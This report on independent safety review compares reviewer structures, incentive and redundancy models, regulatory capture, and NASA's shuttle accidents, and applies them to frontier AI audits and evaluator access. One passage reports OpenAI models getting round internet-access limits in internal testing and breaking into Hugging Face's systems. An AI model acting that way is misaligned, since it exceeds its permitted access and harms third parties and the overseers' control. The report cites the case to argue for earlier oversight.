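# Independent Safety Review Before the Release of High-Risk Technology

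## Who reviews a dangerous system before its release

Independent safety review is the examination of a hazardous system, by people who did not build it, to judge whether it is safe enough to release. Reviewers may run tests, read documents or inspect a factory. In this report, "release" means a step that exposes others to the danger, such as a launch, a certification or a product's publication. It also includes the first use of an AI model inside the company that made it. Space agencies, aircraft makers, nuclear operators and banks have long practised some form of safety review, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have begun to do so more recently.

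### Three places to put a reviewer

In programme-level review, the reviewers are on the team that has to deliver the system or answer to that team's manager. A central safety authority belongs to the same organisation but has its own staff, budget and reporting line. External reviewers come from outside the organisation. An organisation can use all three kinds of review on the same system.

Reviewers inside a programme know the most about it. They saw the tests fail, they know which part arrived late from the supplier, and they need no briefing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, rests much of its case on this knowledge. It argues that outside assessment can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it. An industry body could be expected to take that view, but people who want far more outside scrutiny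 also grant that insiders see more.

What programme reviewers see badly is whatever they have got used to. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe two ways this happens. Members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together, which psychologists call groupthink. And a company that wants to ship on time puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their questions or sign early. Neither requires anyone to be dishonest. (The lead author works at an institute devoted to AI auditing, so he too has a stake in the argument.)

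NASA is the usual model for the central level, and advocates of having one usually cite the loss of two space shuttles. The agency has two parallel lines of authority, one held by programme managers and the other by individuals called "technical authorities". Technical authorities give an independent view within their own field, and NASA funds them from outside the programmes they check (NASA, 2013). NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* list three kinds: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. When a programme manager and a technical authority disagree, the dispute goes to the next level in both lines.

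Reviewers in a central safety office can read internal files and question engineers without first negotiating a contract, and they have no delivery date of their own. But at NASA, the safety office and the projects it reviews both ultimately report to the Administrator. Pressure on the head of the organisation from a budget cut or a publicly promised date can therefore affect the safety office too.

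Outsiders are freer of that pressure, and those who work with several companies can recognise a fault at one that they have seen at another. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems in AI models, which the developers fixed before release. Outsiders' access is limited, however. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers have mostly worked through an external interface. They could send a model questions and tasks and study its responses, but they could not see how the company used or monitored the model.

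### Evaluation, audit and inspection

An evaluation is a test of what a system can do or tends to do. An engineer fires a rocket engine on a stand; a tester gives an AI model a set of protected computers and counts how many it breaks into. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more widely, for measurements of organisations as well.)

An audit checks an organisation's claims and practices against a stated standard. Suppose the AI company has promised to run that break-in test before every release. An auditor looks for proof that staff ran it on the right model and acted on the result, but may never test the model directly. A company can therefore pass an audit against a weak standard and still have a dangerous product, and the public may not notice. Brundage and colleagues use the term "expectations gap" for people's belief that an audit guarantees more than the auditor had a mandate to check.

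An inspector is an official with a legal right to enter a site, look around and ask questions. Charnock and colleagues cite American statutes and regulations that provide for onsite checks in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Some inspectors, known as resident inspectors, are permanently posted at the site. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, is an outside assessor who works inside a company by agreement with it. Both may work on site and read similar files, but the evaluator has no legal power to stay if the company ends the agreement.

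These methods catch different faults, so it matters which one a reviewer used. The Frontier Model Forum describes how they differ for AI. Someone who reads the safety documents can spot bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence that there is none. But the documents describe the system as its designers intended it, and the running system may differ. Repeating the company's tests can expose errors in how staff ran them, but it does not establish that the tests measure the right thing. For example, a quiz on microbiology may show little about whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The Forum also counts hiring specialists to build tests that a company lacks the skill to build as third-party assessment. This may be very useful, but it adds to the company's own testing more than it provides independent review.

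### Five questions to ask of any reviewer

The labels "external" and "central" give only a rough idea of how free a reviewer is. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, which describes the agency's independent checking of software, uses a finer scheme from the engineering body IEEE that divides independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, use similar dimensions and define independence as freedom to work without interference or restraint. For a release decision, it helps to ask who appoints the reviewer, who pays, what the reviewer may see and publish, and whether the reviewer can stop the release.

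Appointing a reviewer also involves deciding who controls the review. Managerial independence in NASA's sense means that the reviewers decide which parts of the system to examine, with which techniques and on what schedule. A company that appoints a distinguished outsider but limits the questions they may ask keeps most of its control over the review. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early AI audits which found that many "external" assessments were hybrids of this kind, in which the developer selected the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could veto publication of bad results.

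A reviewer who depends on the client for next year's contract has a reason to be agreeable. Over time, the reviewer may come to serve the client's interests, which scholars of regulation call capture. Even at NASA, where a central directorate funds the software checkers, projects may also buy services from them directly.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, sets out three grades of access for evaluators. Black-box access lets them see only a model's answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its inner workings, and white-box access opens up everything, including the training data and the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Wider access carries a risk, because anyone who steals the weights has the model. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to have access to staff,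 internal logs and monitoring systems, comparable to that of employees who do similar work, and they want the company to give a reason whenever it refuses a request.

The public may learn nothing about a review, learn only that it took place, or receive a summary or a detailed report. Who controls the final text matters a great deal. Charnock and colleagues would let the company redact sensitive information but leave editorial control with the evaluator, who would also tell readers whether the redactions affect the conclusions.

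Stop authority, the power to prevent or delay a release, is the rarest of the five in AI. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that independent evaluators can examine AI models and give warnings but cannot stop a release. The escalation routes that Charnock and colleagues discuss would take a warning to someone with more power (a senior employee, the board or a government body) without giving the evaluator any power to stop the release. Formal authority may not be enough either. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop power that nobody has used or tested as only a claim. That seems right, though a reviewer whose objections are usually heeded early would also have few stops to show.

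### An invented launch

In a hypothetical case, a private company called Larkfield plans to fly four paying passengers in a capsule that descends by parachute. In one of 24 tests, on a cold morning, the latch that releases the main parachute stuck.

The programme's engineers write the safety argument, the document that explains, with evidence, why the capsule is safe enough to fly. They trace the latch fault to a lubricant that thickens in the cold, replace it, run 12 more cold tests without a failure, and conclude that the latch is sound. The programme manager's review board asks sensible questions about the new lubricant and accepts their conclusion nineteen days before the launch.

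The central safety office reads the argument next. One of its engineers notices that all 12 tests used new latches, while the latch in the capsule has been there for seven months. She asks for six tests on aged latches, which would take three weeks. The manager refuses. Both pass the dispute up their reporting lines until it reaches the chief executive.

Meanwhile, a technician inside the programme who agrees with the safety office puts his objection in writing. NASA has a procedure for this kind of "dissenting opinion", which its *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's* defines as a disagreement that someone judges important enough for higher management to decide and specifically asks to have recorded. If Larkfield files the technician's note after the decision, Rosenbacke and colleagues would object that the record will show that somebody heard him, but not that he could have changed anything. They would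 also want the challenge to come from someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch going ahead, which is true of the safety engineer but probably not of the technician.

Larkfield has also hired a panel of three parachute specialists. They have read the safety argument and spent two days interviewing staff, but they have not handled a latch. One of them worked on another firm's capsule and remembers that the same lubricant dried out in storage, which nobody at Larkfield knew. But the panel hears of the technician's dissent only because the head of safety chooses to pass it on.

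| | Programme review board | Central safety office | Outside panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Programme manager | Chief executive | Chief executive, by contract |
| Who pays it? | The programme | Head office | Larkfield, per review |
| What may it see? | Everything | Everything, on request | The safety argument and the staff it interviews |
| What may it publish? | Nothing | Nothing outside the company | A summary, once Larkfield has approved it |
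| Can it stop the launch? | No | It can hold the launch until the chief executive rules | No |

The panel is the only external body of the three, but it sees less than the safety office and has less power over the release date. The chief executive appoints both the panel and the safety office.

She postpones the launch for the extra tests. The aged latches all open, but slowly near freezing, so she limits flights to warmer days. Some risk remains, and someone has to accept it. Under an older NASA policy, NPD 8700.1E, the safety authority had to approve the risk formally, and anyone whose safety was at stake had to consent, together with a supervisor. The US military standard MIL-STD-882E, as quoted on the reference site AcqNotes, similarly requires a representative of the users to concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk. Following these rules, the chief executive and the head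 of safety both sign, and the passengers sign to confirm that they know about the latch, but the people who live under the flight path sign nothing. A later version of the NASA policy, NPD 8700.1F, allows an authorised official to consent on behalf of those exposed. For Larkfield's neighbours, that official would presumably have to be a public regulator.

The challenge changed the plan here, even though neither the panel nor the safety office made the final decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that change after a challenge is a better indicator of control than the number of stops.

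### Why an AI model's release is different

The latch cannot harm passengers or people under the flight path until Larkfield launches. An AI model may cause harm before its release, because developers use their most capable models in their own research and operations, often before any customer sees them. Charnock and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which OpenAI's models got round limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A review shortly before release would have been too late to prevent the break-in.

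This is the reason for counting first internal use as a release, though even that may be too late. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, and want the earlier ones recorded too, such as which tests the company ran and which incidents it classed as minor.

The other difference is that the developer can keep changing the model after release. It may retrain the model, connect it to new tools or alter the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding lapse automatically once a condition fails. Older industries face a slower version of this problem. Under MIL-STD-882E, when field reports show that a hazard is worse than people thought, someone has to accept the revised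 risk again. AI is unusual in how often this could happen. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend continuous assessment instead of a single review before publication.

The usefulness of a safety finding made after release depends on how the company released the model. If customers can use the model only through the company's servers, the company can withdraw or restrict it the same day. If the company has published the weights, anyone may have downloaded a copy, and those copies cannot be recalled. The authority to stop that kind of release is therefore useful only beforehand, as with a rocket launch.

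## Theoretical reasons for and against separating reviewer from builder

Larkfield's programme manager refused to wait three weeks for tests on aged latches. A manager can make such a choice without being careless, by counting the costs to the company but not the costs to everyone else. A few invented numbers show how much the result can change when everyone's costs are counted.

### Whose losses the builder counts

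Suppose releasing on time is worth 100 to the builder and an accident would do 10,000 in damage. The builder would bear 1,000 of that in lost orders and legal claims, and passengers and neighbours would bear the rest. The builder expects to gain from release if the chance of an accident is below 10%, but someone who counted all the damage would release only if it were below 1%. At a 5% chance, the builder goes ahead because it gains 100 against an expected loss of 50, although the expected damage to everyone together is 500.

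Better information does not close this gap. A reviewer who reports that the chance is exactly 5% has told the builder nothing that would change its decision. To change it, the reviewer needs stop authority or some other way to make release cost the builder more. (Publishing the finding might do it.)

The gap narrows as the builder's share of the damage grows, and a builder that bore all the damage would stop at 1% without an outsider's help. In aviation the builder's share may be large. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer 2009), a study of how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, describes how airlines cancelled their options to buy the DC-10 after a run of accidents in the 1970s and 1980s. Few airlines bought its successor, and the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, eventually had to merge with Boeing. Official inquiries have cited this kind of self-interest to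 defend letting manufacturers' own engineers do much of the FAA's checking.

Downer finds the argument credible but incomplete, because manufacturers more or less stake their survival on each new design. In the invented numbers, releasing on time might be worth 500 to a builder if a delay would give a rival a big order. A builder that bore half the damage would then still release at any chance of an accident below 10%. The public gains little from one manufacturer winning the order over another, so the highest chance worth accepting for the public barely changes. Bankruptcy makes the problem worse, because a company cannot lose more than it owns, however large the accident.

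Separation can also produce the opposite error. A reviewer who receives none of the 100 but takes the blame for an accident has a reason to refuse every release. If the chance of an accident is 0.5%, refusing gives up a benefit of 100 to avoid an expected damage of 50.

### What a second reviewer adds

Builders also miss flaws they would have fixed, so a second reviewer may help even if everyone's incentives are sound. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of flaws. Two who work independently will both miss a flaw 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If they rely on the same evidence in half of all cases, such as a single test report, and so catch or miss the flaw together, they miss 20% in that half and 4% in the other, an average of 12%. If they work independently but each is less careful because the other exists, and misses 50%, the pair misses 25%, which is worse than one careful reviewer.

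| Reviewers | Each misses | All miss |
|---|---|---|
| One, careful | 20% | 20% |
| Two, careful and independent | 20% | 4% |
| Two, careful, same evidence in half of cases | 20% | 12% |
| Two, relaxed but independent | 50% | 25% |
| Two, relaxed, same evidence in half of cases | 50% | 37.5% |

Shared evidence also leaves less room for carelessness. Two independent reviewers can each have a miss rate of up to about 45% before they do worse together than one careful reviewer, but that limit falls to about 31% if they share evidence in half of cases.

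The best-known warning about this comes from the political scientist Scott Sagan. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US Congress to add more guards at nuclear sites, and *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argued that this could make the sites less secure. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan sets out Sagan's three reasons and simulates them. One is "common-mode error", a single fault that brings down the whole system. A four-engine aircraft is less likely to lose all its thrust than a two-engine one, but it has more engines that can catch fire, and one fire may destroy it. Similarly, an added guard could be an infiltrator, and an added reviewer of an AI model might let the weights leak.

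Sagan's term "social shirking" refers to the relaxation in the table. He used "overcompensation" to mean that people who feel protected take more risks. For example, a programme team might send half-checked work to the safety office because it assumed someone there would find the faults.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives NASA's Genesis spacecraft as an example of shirking. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, but it crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers contributed to the failure. That may be true, but reviewers who all read the same drawings could also make the same mistake without shirking.

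In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, managers keep hiring guards until security reaches a target. Shirking alone wastes effort but does not make this policy backfire. Infiltration does make it backfire, unless the managers' capacity to supervise grows with the guard force. The shirking result depends partly on the assumption that no guard ever loses more than 45% of their effectiveness.

Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, derives the relaxation from incentives instead of assuming it. Each checker chooses a personal miss rate, m, to minimise the expected punishment plus the cost of effort, c(m), which rises as m falls. The expected punishment is the chance that a flaw exists, times everyone's miss rates multiplied together, times the penalty if all of them miss it. An extra checker reduces the expected punishment, so everyone relaxes a little. The group still improves only if the size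 of m × c″(m)/c′(m) exceeds 1, which means that a 1% rise in the miss rate cuts the saving from relaxing further by more than 1%.

The table's numbers illustrate this condition. Suppose two reviewers would each miss 20% alone. If the ratio is always 1, each will miss 45% when paired and they will jointly miss 20%, so the second adds nothing. If the ratio is always 3, each will miss only 30% and they will jointly miss 9%. A second reviewer can therefore be useful despite free-riding, though less useful than the 4% joint miss rate from simple multiplication suggests.

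### Judging engineers in place of aircraft

The arguments so far overlook that the builder knows far more about the technology than any other reviewer. Downer illustrates this gap with one of the FAA's simpler tests, in which engineers fire dead birds from a cannon into a running jet engine. The bird has to strike where the engine is most vulnerable, so experts must first agree where that is. The FAA chose a speed of 200 knots because it believes that faster birds would stress the blades less. The pilots' association doubted this and pointed out that aircraft often fly faster at low altitude. Each number in the test depends on a judgement like this, and an engine must pass many other tests.

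The FAA deals with this by appointing engineers who work for the manufacturer, usually with 15 to 20 years' experience, to check designs on its behalf. By 1993, according to congressional auditors whom Downer cites, these engineers were doing 90 to 95% of the regulatory work. An internal review in 1989 had found that FAA staff did not know the Boeing 747-400's flight management system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements. Downer thinks a larger budget would be only a limited help, because this kind of knowledge comes from working on the system.

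The FAA can assess the people who assess the aircraft, which Downer calls "second-order" regulation. Its officials talk constantly with engineers and learn who is diligent, who is honest and which designs worry other engineers. Regulators elsewhere do the same. A British defence regulator told an interviewer that one organisation could contain groups the regulator would not trust to program a fruit machine and others fit for safety-critical work.

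A distant official without those contacts could not perform this check. But a regulator who learns about an aircraft from its builders shares much of their evidence, so the pair is closer to the 12% in the table than to the 4%. The regulator and builders may also share a definition of safety. The FAA treats a safe aircraft as one that does not crash, and critics complain that this makes it hard to argue for smoke hoods or backward-facing seats, even though about 80% of US airline accidents are survivable. Even an honest reviewer who shared the builders' definition would overlook the same remedies they do.

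### Capture and its limits

Regular contact with the builder also makes capture easier. The economist George Stigler made the idea of capture famous in the 1970s. According to ProMarket's summary in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), powerful private interests may bend government action to protect themselves at the public's expense. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews work by later economists, who describe a hierarchy in which one party wants a job done properly, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent. In this hierarchy, the supervisor and the agent may collude.

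In the invented numbers, a release at a 5% chance of an accident leaves the builder 50 better off, so it could offer a reviewer up to 50 for approval. It would rarely need to offer cash when a renewed contract or a later job would do. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) models a company that can use internal auditors, who are free but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who must be paid but do not collude. In the model, heavier fines are an awkward remedy because a manager with more to lose from a bad report may offer a larger bribe, which makes it more expensive to keep the auditor honest. The model assumes that external auditors never collude, which fits poorly with the AI assessors whom developers select and pay. How far such payment sways a reviewer is a question for experiments.

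Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, call it weak if the regulation still does more good than harm and strong if it does not. Suppose a review prevents $100 million of harm and costs $60 million. If capture takes away $25 million of the benefit, the public is still $15 million better off with the review than without it. If capture takes away $50 million, the public would be better off without the review. Moss and Carpenter find little credible evidence of strong capture and suspect that it is rare. They also caution that in a complex field even a public-spirited regulator has to rely on the industry's information, so the FAA's dependence on Boeing's engineers does not by itself prove capture.

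Separate pay and reporting lines offer little defence against what the same volume calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that acting on it serves the public. The remedies Moss and Carpenter list include official devil's advocates within an agency and independent experts from varied backgrounds. Both work by bringing in people who think differently, which the redundancy arithmetic also supports.

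### When two parties share the responsibility

Another objection to separation is that the builder and the reviewer may each leave responsibility for safety to the other. Downer quotes two statements by FAA officials. In 1990 a senior official told a safety conference that the agency "does not and cannot serve as a guarantor of aviation safety", and that the responsibility lay with manufacturers and airlines. After an airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, the agency's head assured a Senate inquiry that when the FAA called an airline safe to fly, it was safe. A manufacturer could cite the later statement as evidence that the regulator had vouched for its aircraft, and the regulator could cite the earlier one to deny this.

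In the incentive model, if official approval lets the builder shift half of its losses onto others, its share of the damage falls from 1,000 to 500, and it becomes willing to release whenever the chance of that damage is below 20%. A reviewer who catches little could then leave the public worse off than no reviewer. This risk seems too small a reason to let builders review themselves, but it is a good reason to keep them fully liable after a reviewer approves the release.

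### Protecting reviewers from dismissal

An internal safety office has access that outsiders lack, but the chief executive can usually replace its staff. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), an essay in Lawfare, proposes to fix this by borrowing from bodies such as the US Federal Reserve. The Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself from interest on government securities.

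Caputo applies the idea to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as it stood in 2024. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, they rotated every year, and nothing protected them from removal. The group decided which of the technical team's warnings reached the leadership and the board. So the board, whose job included checking the chief executive, depended for its information on people the chief executive had chosen. Caputo would have the board ratify appointments, protect members from removal, and give their work dedicated funding that does not depend on the company's growth. Members would report directly to the board, which had already formed a safety committee.

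Judged by the incentive model, the proposal does fairly well, because a reviewer who cannot lose their job for reporting a 5% chance of disaster can report it more freely. But the reviewer still only advises, and leadership decides, subject to the board's veto. A salary fund would also not be enough if the reviewers held shares that rise in value with each release. And the proposal does not improve the redundancy arithmetic unless the group can order its own tests, because a reviewer who reads only the programme's reports will miss whatever they leave out, however secure the job.

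The greater weakness is enforcement. A statute protects the Fed's governors, whereas a company's board can repeal its own rules. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within days, and new directors eventually replaced the board. Caputo concedes that internal institutions may not be enough and that government regulation would still be necessary. He also concedes that protected reviewers would cause friction and delay, and that American law has been turning against independent agencies for similar reasons. He replies that a president at least serves the public, while a company's profit motive can conflict with the public interest, so insulating reviewers is easier to justify inside a company. This is a persuasive reason to want protected reviewers, but the company could still withdraw their protection just as easily.

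### Where the models stop

Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which a single guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so that with six guards nobody does anything. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, changed one assumption: each added guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85. Six guards then stop about 91% of attacks, if any one guard is enough to stop an attack.

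Bunn also sketched a version in which each added guard at first makes the others more effective, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. Reviewers may behave similarly. A lone safety engineer who expects the chief executive to overrule her might keep quiet, but speak up once a colleague shares her doubts.

Each of these assumptions is plausible, and Bunn concluded that first principles give no basis for choosing between the resulting curves. He suggested collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into nuclear sites. Someone could test safety reviewers in a similar way by planting known flaws in a safety argument and counting how many the reviewers find, alone and in pairs. This would measure how many flaws they miss and how often they miss the same ones. It would reveal little about whether a reviewer who finds a real flaw will insist on it when the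 launch is nineteen days away.

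## NASA's shuttle accidents and the case for a central safety authority

Accident investigators can study whether a reviewer will keep objecting to a flaw under deadline pressure, because they reconstruct who raised a concern, who heard it and what came of it. Both of NASA's space shuttle disasters led to inquiries of this kind. In both cases, some engineers had been worried and managers had gone ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, when a seal in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, because insulating foam from its fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch and hot air entered through the damage.

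### Challenger's absent safety staff

After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground in 1967, Congress required NASA to have separate safety offices at headquarters and at its human spaceflight centres. In 1986, these offices were funded through the programmes they checked. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the offices let NASA treat safety as a distinct function but did not make it independent.

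On the evening before Challenger's launch, 34 people in three places discussed the forecast by telephone for two and a half hours. Engineers at Morton-Thiokol, the company responsible for the booster motors, recommended a delay because NASA had never launched in such cold. They wanted a minimum launch temperature of 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA's booster manager asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, was sure that cold made the seals perform worse but had no data to show by how much. Thiokol's managers then conferred off the line, and a senior vice president told them to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The managers voted without the engineers, and the company withdrew its objection. No safety official took part in the call, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board later noted that nobody had thought to invite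 one.

The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, called this a "silent safety system". It blamed budget cuts that had left the safety staff too small, with little independence and no authority. It recommended a new safety office whose head would be independent of the programmes, report directly to NASA's Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency.

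NASA created the office within months but left out much of what the commission had asked for. The office's head set policy but did not direct the safety staff at the centres, who still got most of their funding from the activities they oversaw. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation and recommended central funding, which NASA did not adopt.

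### Columbia's silent safety staff

By 2003 the shuttle programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the amount of checking it received depended partly on its budget. The programme manager had a safety staff of one. An official at Johnson Space Center in Houston represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at the same time, and also ran the safety review before each launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that he was expected to independently assess his own activities.

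The day after Columbia's launch, engineers saw on film that foam had struck the wing, and they asked for pictures of it in orbit. Managers refused and asked them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the pictures. The engineers relied instead on a computer model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The managers running the mission heard only a three-minute version of the engineers' 40-minute briefing.

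Safety officials attended the meetings of all three groups that handled the problem, and they listened and agreed. The simplest lesson from Challenger, that someone from the safety office should have been on the call, is therefore not enough.

The board explained that the safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources and could not carry out its own detailed analysis. Safety staff therefore had to choose between approving the programme's work without checking it and arguing in committee against people who nearly always knew more. Their inability to do their own analysis may have mattered as much as who paid them. After the accident, the board tested how well the wing's panels withstood foam strikes, and it argued that safety experts at a healthier NASA would have had the authority to run such tests before the accident.

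Dependence on the programme only partly explains the silence. Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years, and each safe landing made the damage look more like a maintenance problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had called this process the "normalization of deviance" in her study of Challenger, where NASA had come to accept partly burned seals in the same way. Separate funding would probably not have changed that view of foam.

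### Who owns the rules

The board's main organisational remedy, recommendation 7.5-1, concerned technical requirements and waivers. A requirement is a rule the design must meet, such as the shuttle's original rule that foam must not strike the vehicle. A waiver is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. The shuttle programme was responsible for cost and schedule, but it also controlled the requirements and the waivers. NASA listed 4,222 hazards in its most serious categories, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

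The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would be responsible for technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would do its own hazard analysis, decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

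The power to define an anomaly could have mattered to Columbia. In October 2002, a large piece of foam hit a booster on the shuttle Atlantis. Programme managers gave the event a lower status than they had given earlier strikes of that type, and put off the deadline for corrective action until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's. Engineers with no schedule to protect would have had less reason to make that choice, though they might still have made it.

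Recommendation 7.5-2 would give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct line authority over the shuttle's safety staff, so that it could manage their work as well as set policy. Recommendation 7.5-3 would reorganise the office responsible for making the shuttle's parts work together, which had left out the orbiter, the part that carries the crew. For these changes, the board required only a detailed plan before the next flight, under recommendation 9.1-1, followed by annual reports to Congress on progress.

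Sole control of waivers comes close to stop authority, since a shuttle that does not meet a requirement cannot fly without a waiver. In 2002, a task force supported by the RAND Corporation had proposed a more direct form of control, in which an independent safety body would hold one of three "keys" to each launch, alongside NASA and the operating contractor. The board thought this proposal imperfect but agreed that an independent safety function should be able to shut down launch preparations.

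### The Navy's example

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took much of this design from organisations with better safety records. Naval Reactors, run jointly by the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors on American warships, which had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. SUBSAFE, which aims to keep submarines from flooding, began two months after the Navy lost the USS Thresher in 1963. According to the board, a programme manager under SUBSAFE can adjust a safety requirement only if both the body that owns the requirement and the separate body that verifies compliance agree.

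At Naval Reactors, the engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, rather than leaving it entirely to a separate office. Programme managers control neither these engineers' authority nor their funding. This helps explain why the board asked for a technical authority as well as a stronger safety office. The director of Naval Reactors serves for at least eight years, and its leaders teach that when nobody dissents, management has to supply the criticism. Since 1996 the organisation had taught more than 5,000 of its staff about the Challenger accident, and NASA's senior managers had recently attended the 143rd session.

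Naval Reactors and the shuttle programme differed in experience as well as organisation. The Navy could learn from thousands of reactor-years, while the whole shuttle fleet had spent about three years in orbit, and the board still considered it experimental. The board also chose its models because they had succeeded. It did not check whether other organisations with the same structure had suffered accidents, or whether any organised like NASA had avoided them.

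The board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre that independently verifies that the US Air Force's rockets are ready for launch. The board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with this check and 14.6% in the commercial sector, and credited the corporation with significantly reducing engineering errors. However, the figures came from a briefing at a forum that the board's notes associate with the corporation itself. The rockets may also have differed in age, design and budget, so how much of the gap independent review explains is unknown.

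### NASA builds a technical authority and rebuilds it

NASA's first version of technical authority closely followed the board's recommendations. The Administrator gave the authority to the chief engineer, who delegated it to named experts called warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the orbiter, and others for an engineering discipline across the agency. Headquarters paid for their work from a pool of funds. On matters of human safety, a warrant holder had as much authority as a programme manager, and headquarters settled disagreements. NASA also created the Engineering and Safety Center, which gave the agency quick access to specialists for urgent technical problems and could supply some of the independent analysis that Columbia's safety staff had lacked.

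A new Administrator, Michael Griffin, changed the system after the first shuttle flight following the Columbia accident. By 2006 NASA was moving technical authority from individual warrant holders to the engineering departments at its centres. These departments reported through the centre directors to the Administrator, outside the programme manager's chain of command. Before a flight, the technical authority would certify that the requirements were adequate for safety, the programme manager would certify that the shuttle met them, and the safety office would certify that the manager had complied.

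NASA now gave technical authority to engineers who worked on the projects, who knew the hardware better but were somewhat less independent. Its present technical authorities developed from this second version. In June 2006, while the change was still under way, the agency had to decide whether to launch Discovery.

### Two no-go votes

The dispute concerned 37 small foam ramps on the fuel tank, which stop ice from forming on metal brackets. On the previous flight, in July 2005, a larger type of ramp had shed about a pound of foam, and NASA had since removed that type. The heaviest piece known to have come off a small ramp weighed 0.121 pounds, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that fatally damaged Columbia (*NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, Los Angeles Times), but studies suggested that larger pieces might break away. NASA classed the risk as "probable/catastrophic",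 which meant that a disaster was probable at some point in the shuttle's remaining flights, then estimated at 16 or 17 (Harwood, 2006, *Debate still rages about shuttle fuel tank foam risks*).

Spaceflight Now reported that engineers had tried a new ramp, but it lost a large chunk in a wind tunnel test in which the old design had only minor shedding. Senior managers therefore kept the old ramp for the time being. The safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, opposed sending the tank to the launch site in that condition, and both voted "no-go" at the two-day flight readiness review in June. NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) described further dissent at the Johnson, Kennedy and Marshall centres.

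Griffin decided to launch. At the briefing recorded in NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), he argued that the crew was not at risk, because if foam damaged Discovery, the astronauts could shelter in the International Space Station until a rescue craft arrived. He admitted that he would have had to think harder without that option. He also cited the shuttle's retirement in 2010, which left four years to finish building the station. He doubted that "probable" was the right word, since the ramps had not destroyed a shuttle in 114 flights.

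His statistical point has some merit. If "probable" meant an even chance of disaster over 16 flights, the odds of 114 flights without one would be below 1%. But if the chance over 16 flights were one in three, 114 flights without a disaster would happen about one time in 20, so the record could not rule out a serious danger. NASA could have made this argument before Columbia, after 112 launches in which foam had not destroyed a shuttle. The Columbia board had listed reliance on past success among the causes of that accident. Griffin himself called it a warning sign that NASA's models predicted a worse problem than the flight data showed.

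Discovery flew in July and returned safely. One safe flight does not show who was right, because a 50% chance of disaster over 16 flights is only about a 4% chance on each.

### Dissent without a veto

The two votes did have an effect. O'Connor told reporters that he had voted no-go partly to send the decision up to Griffin. The programme manager, Wayne Hale, had similarly put the ramps at the top of the risk chart because he thought the danger too great for someone in his position to accept alone. The dissent also left a public record. Managers signed a certificate before each flight, and the Columbia board had complained that when everyone signs by consensus, nobody is accountable. This time O'Connor and Scolese crossed out the sentence saying that they concurred with the launch. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) reports that O'Connor instead wrote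 by hand that he was "no go based on loss of vehicle risk" but would not appeal Griffin's acceptance of that risk, and that Scolese wrote much the same.

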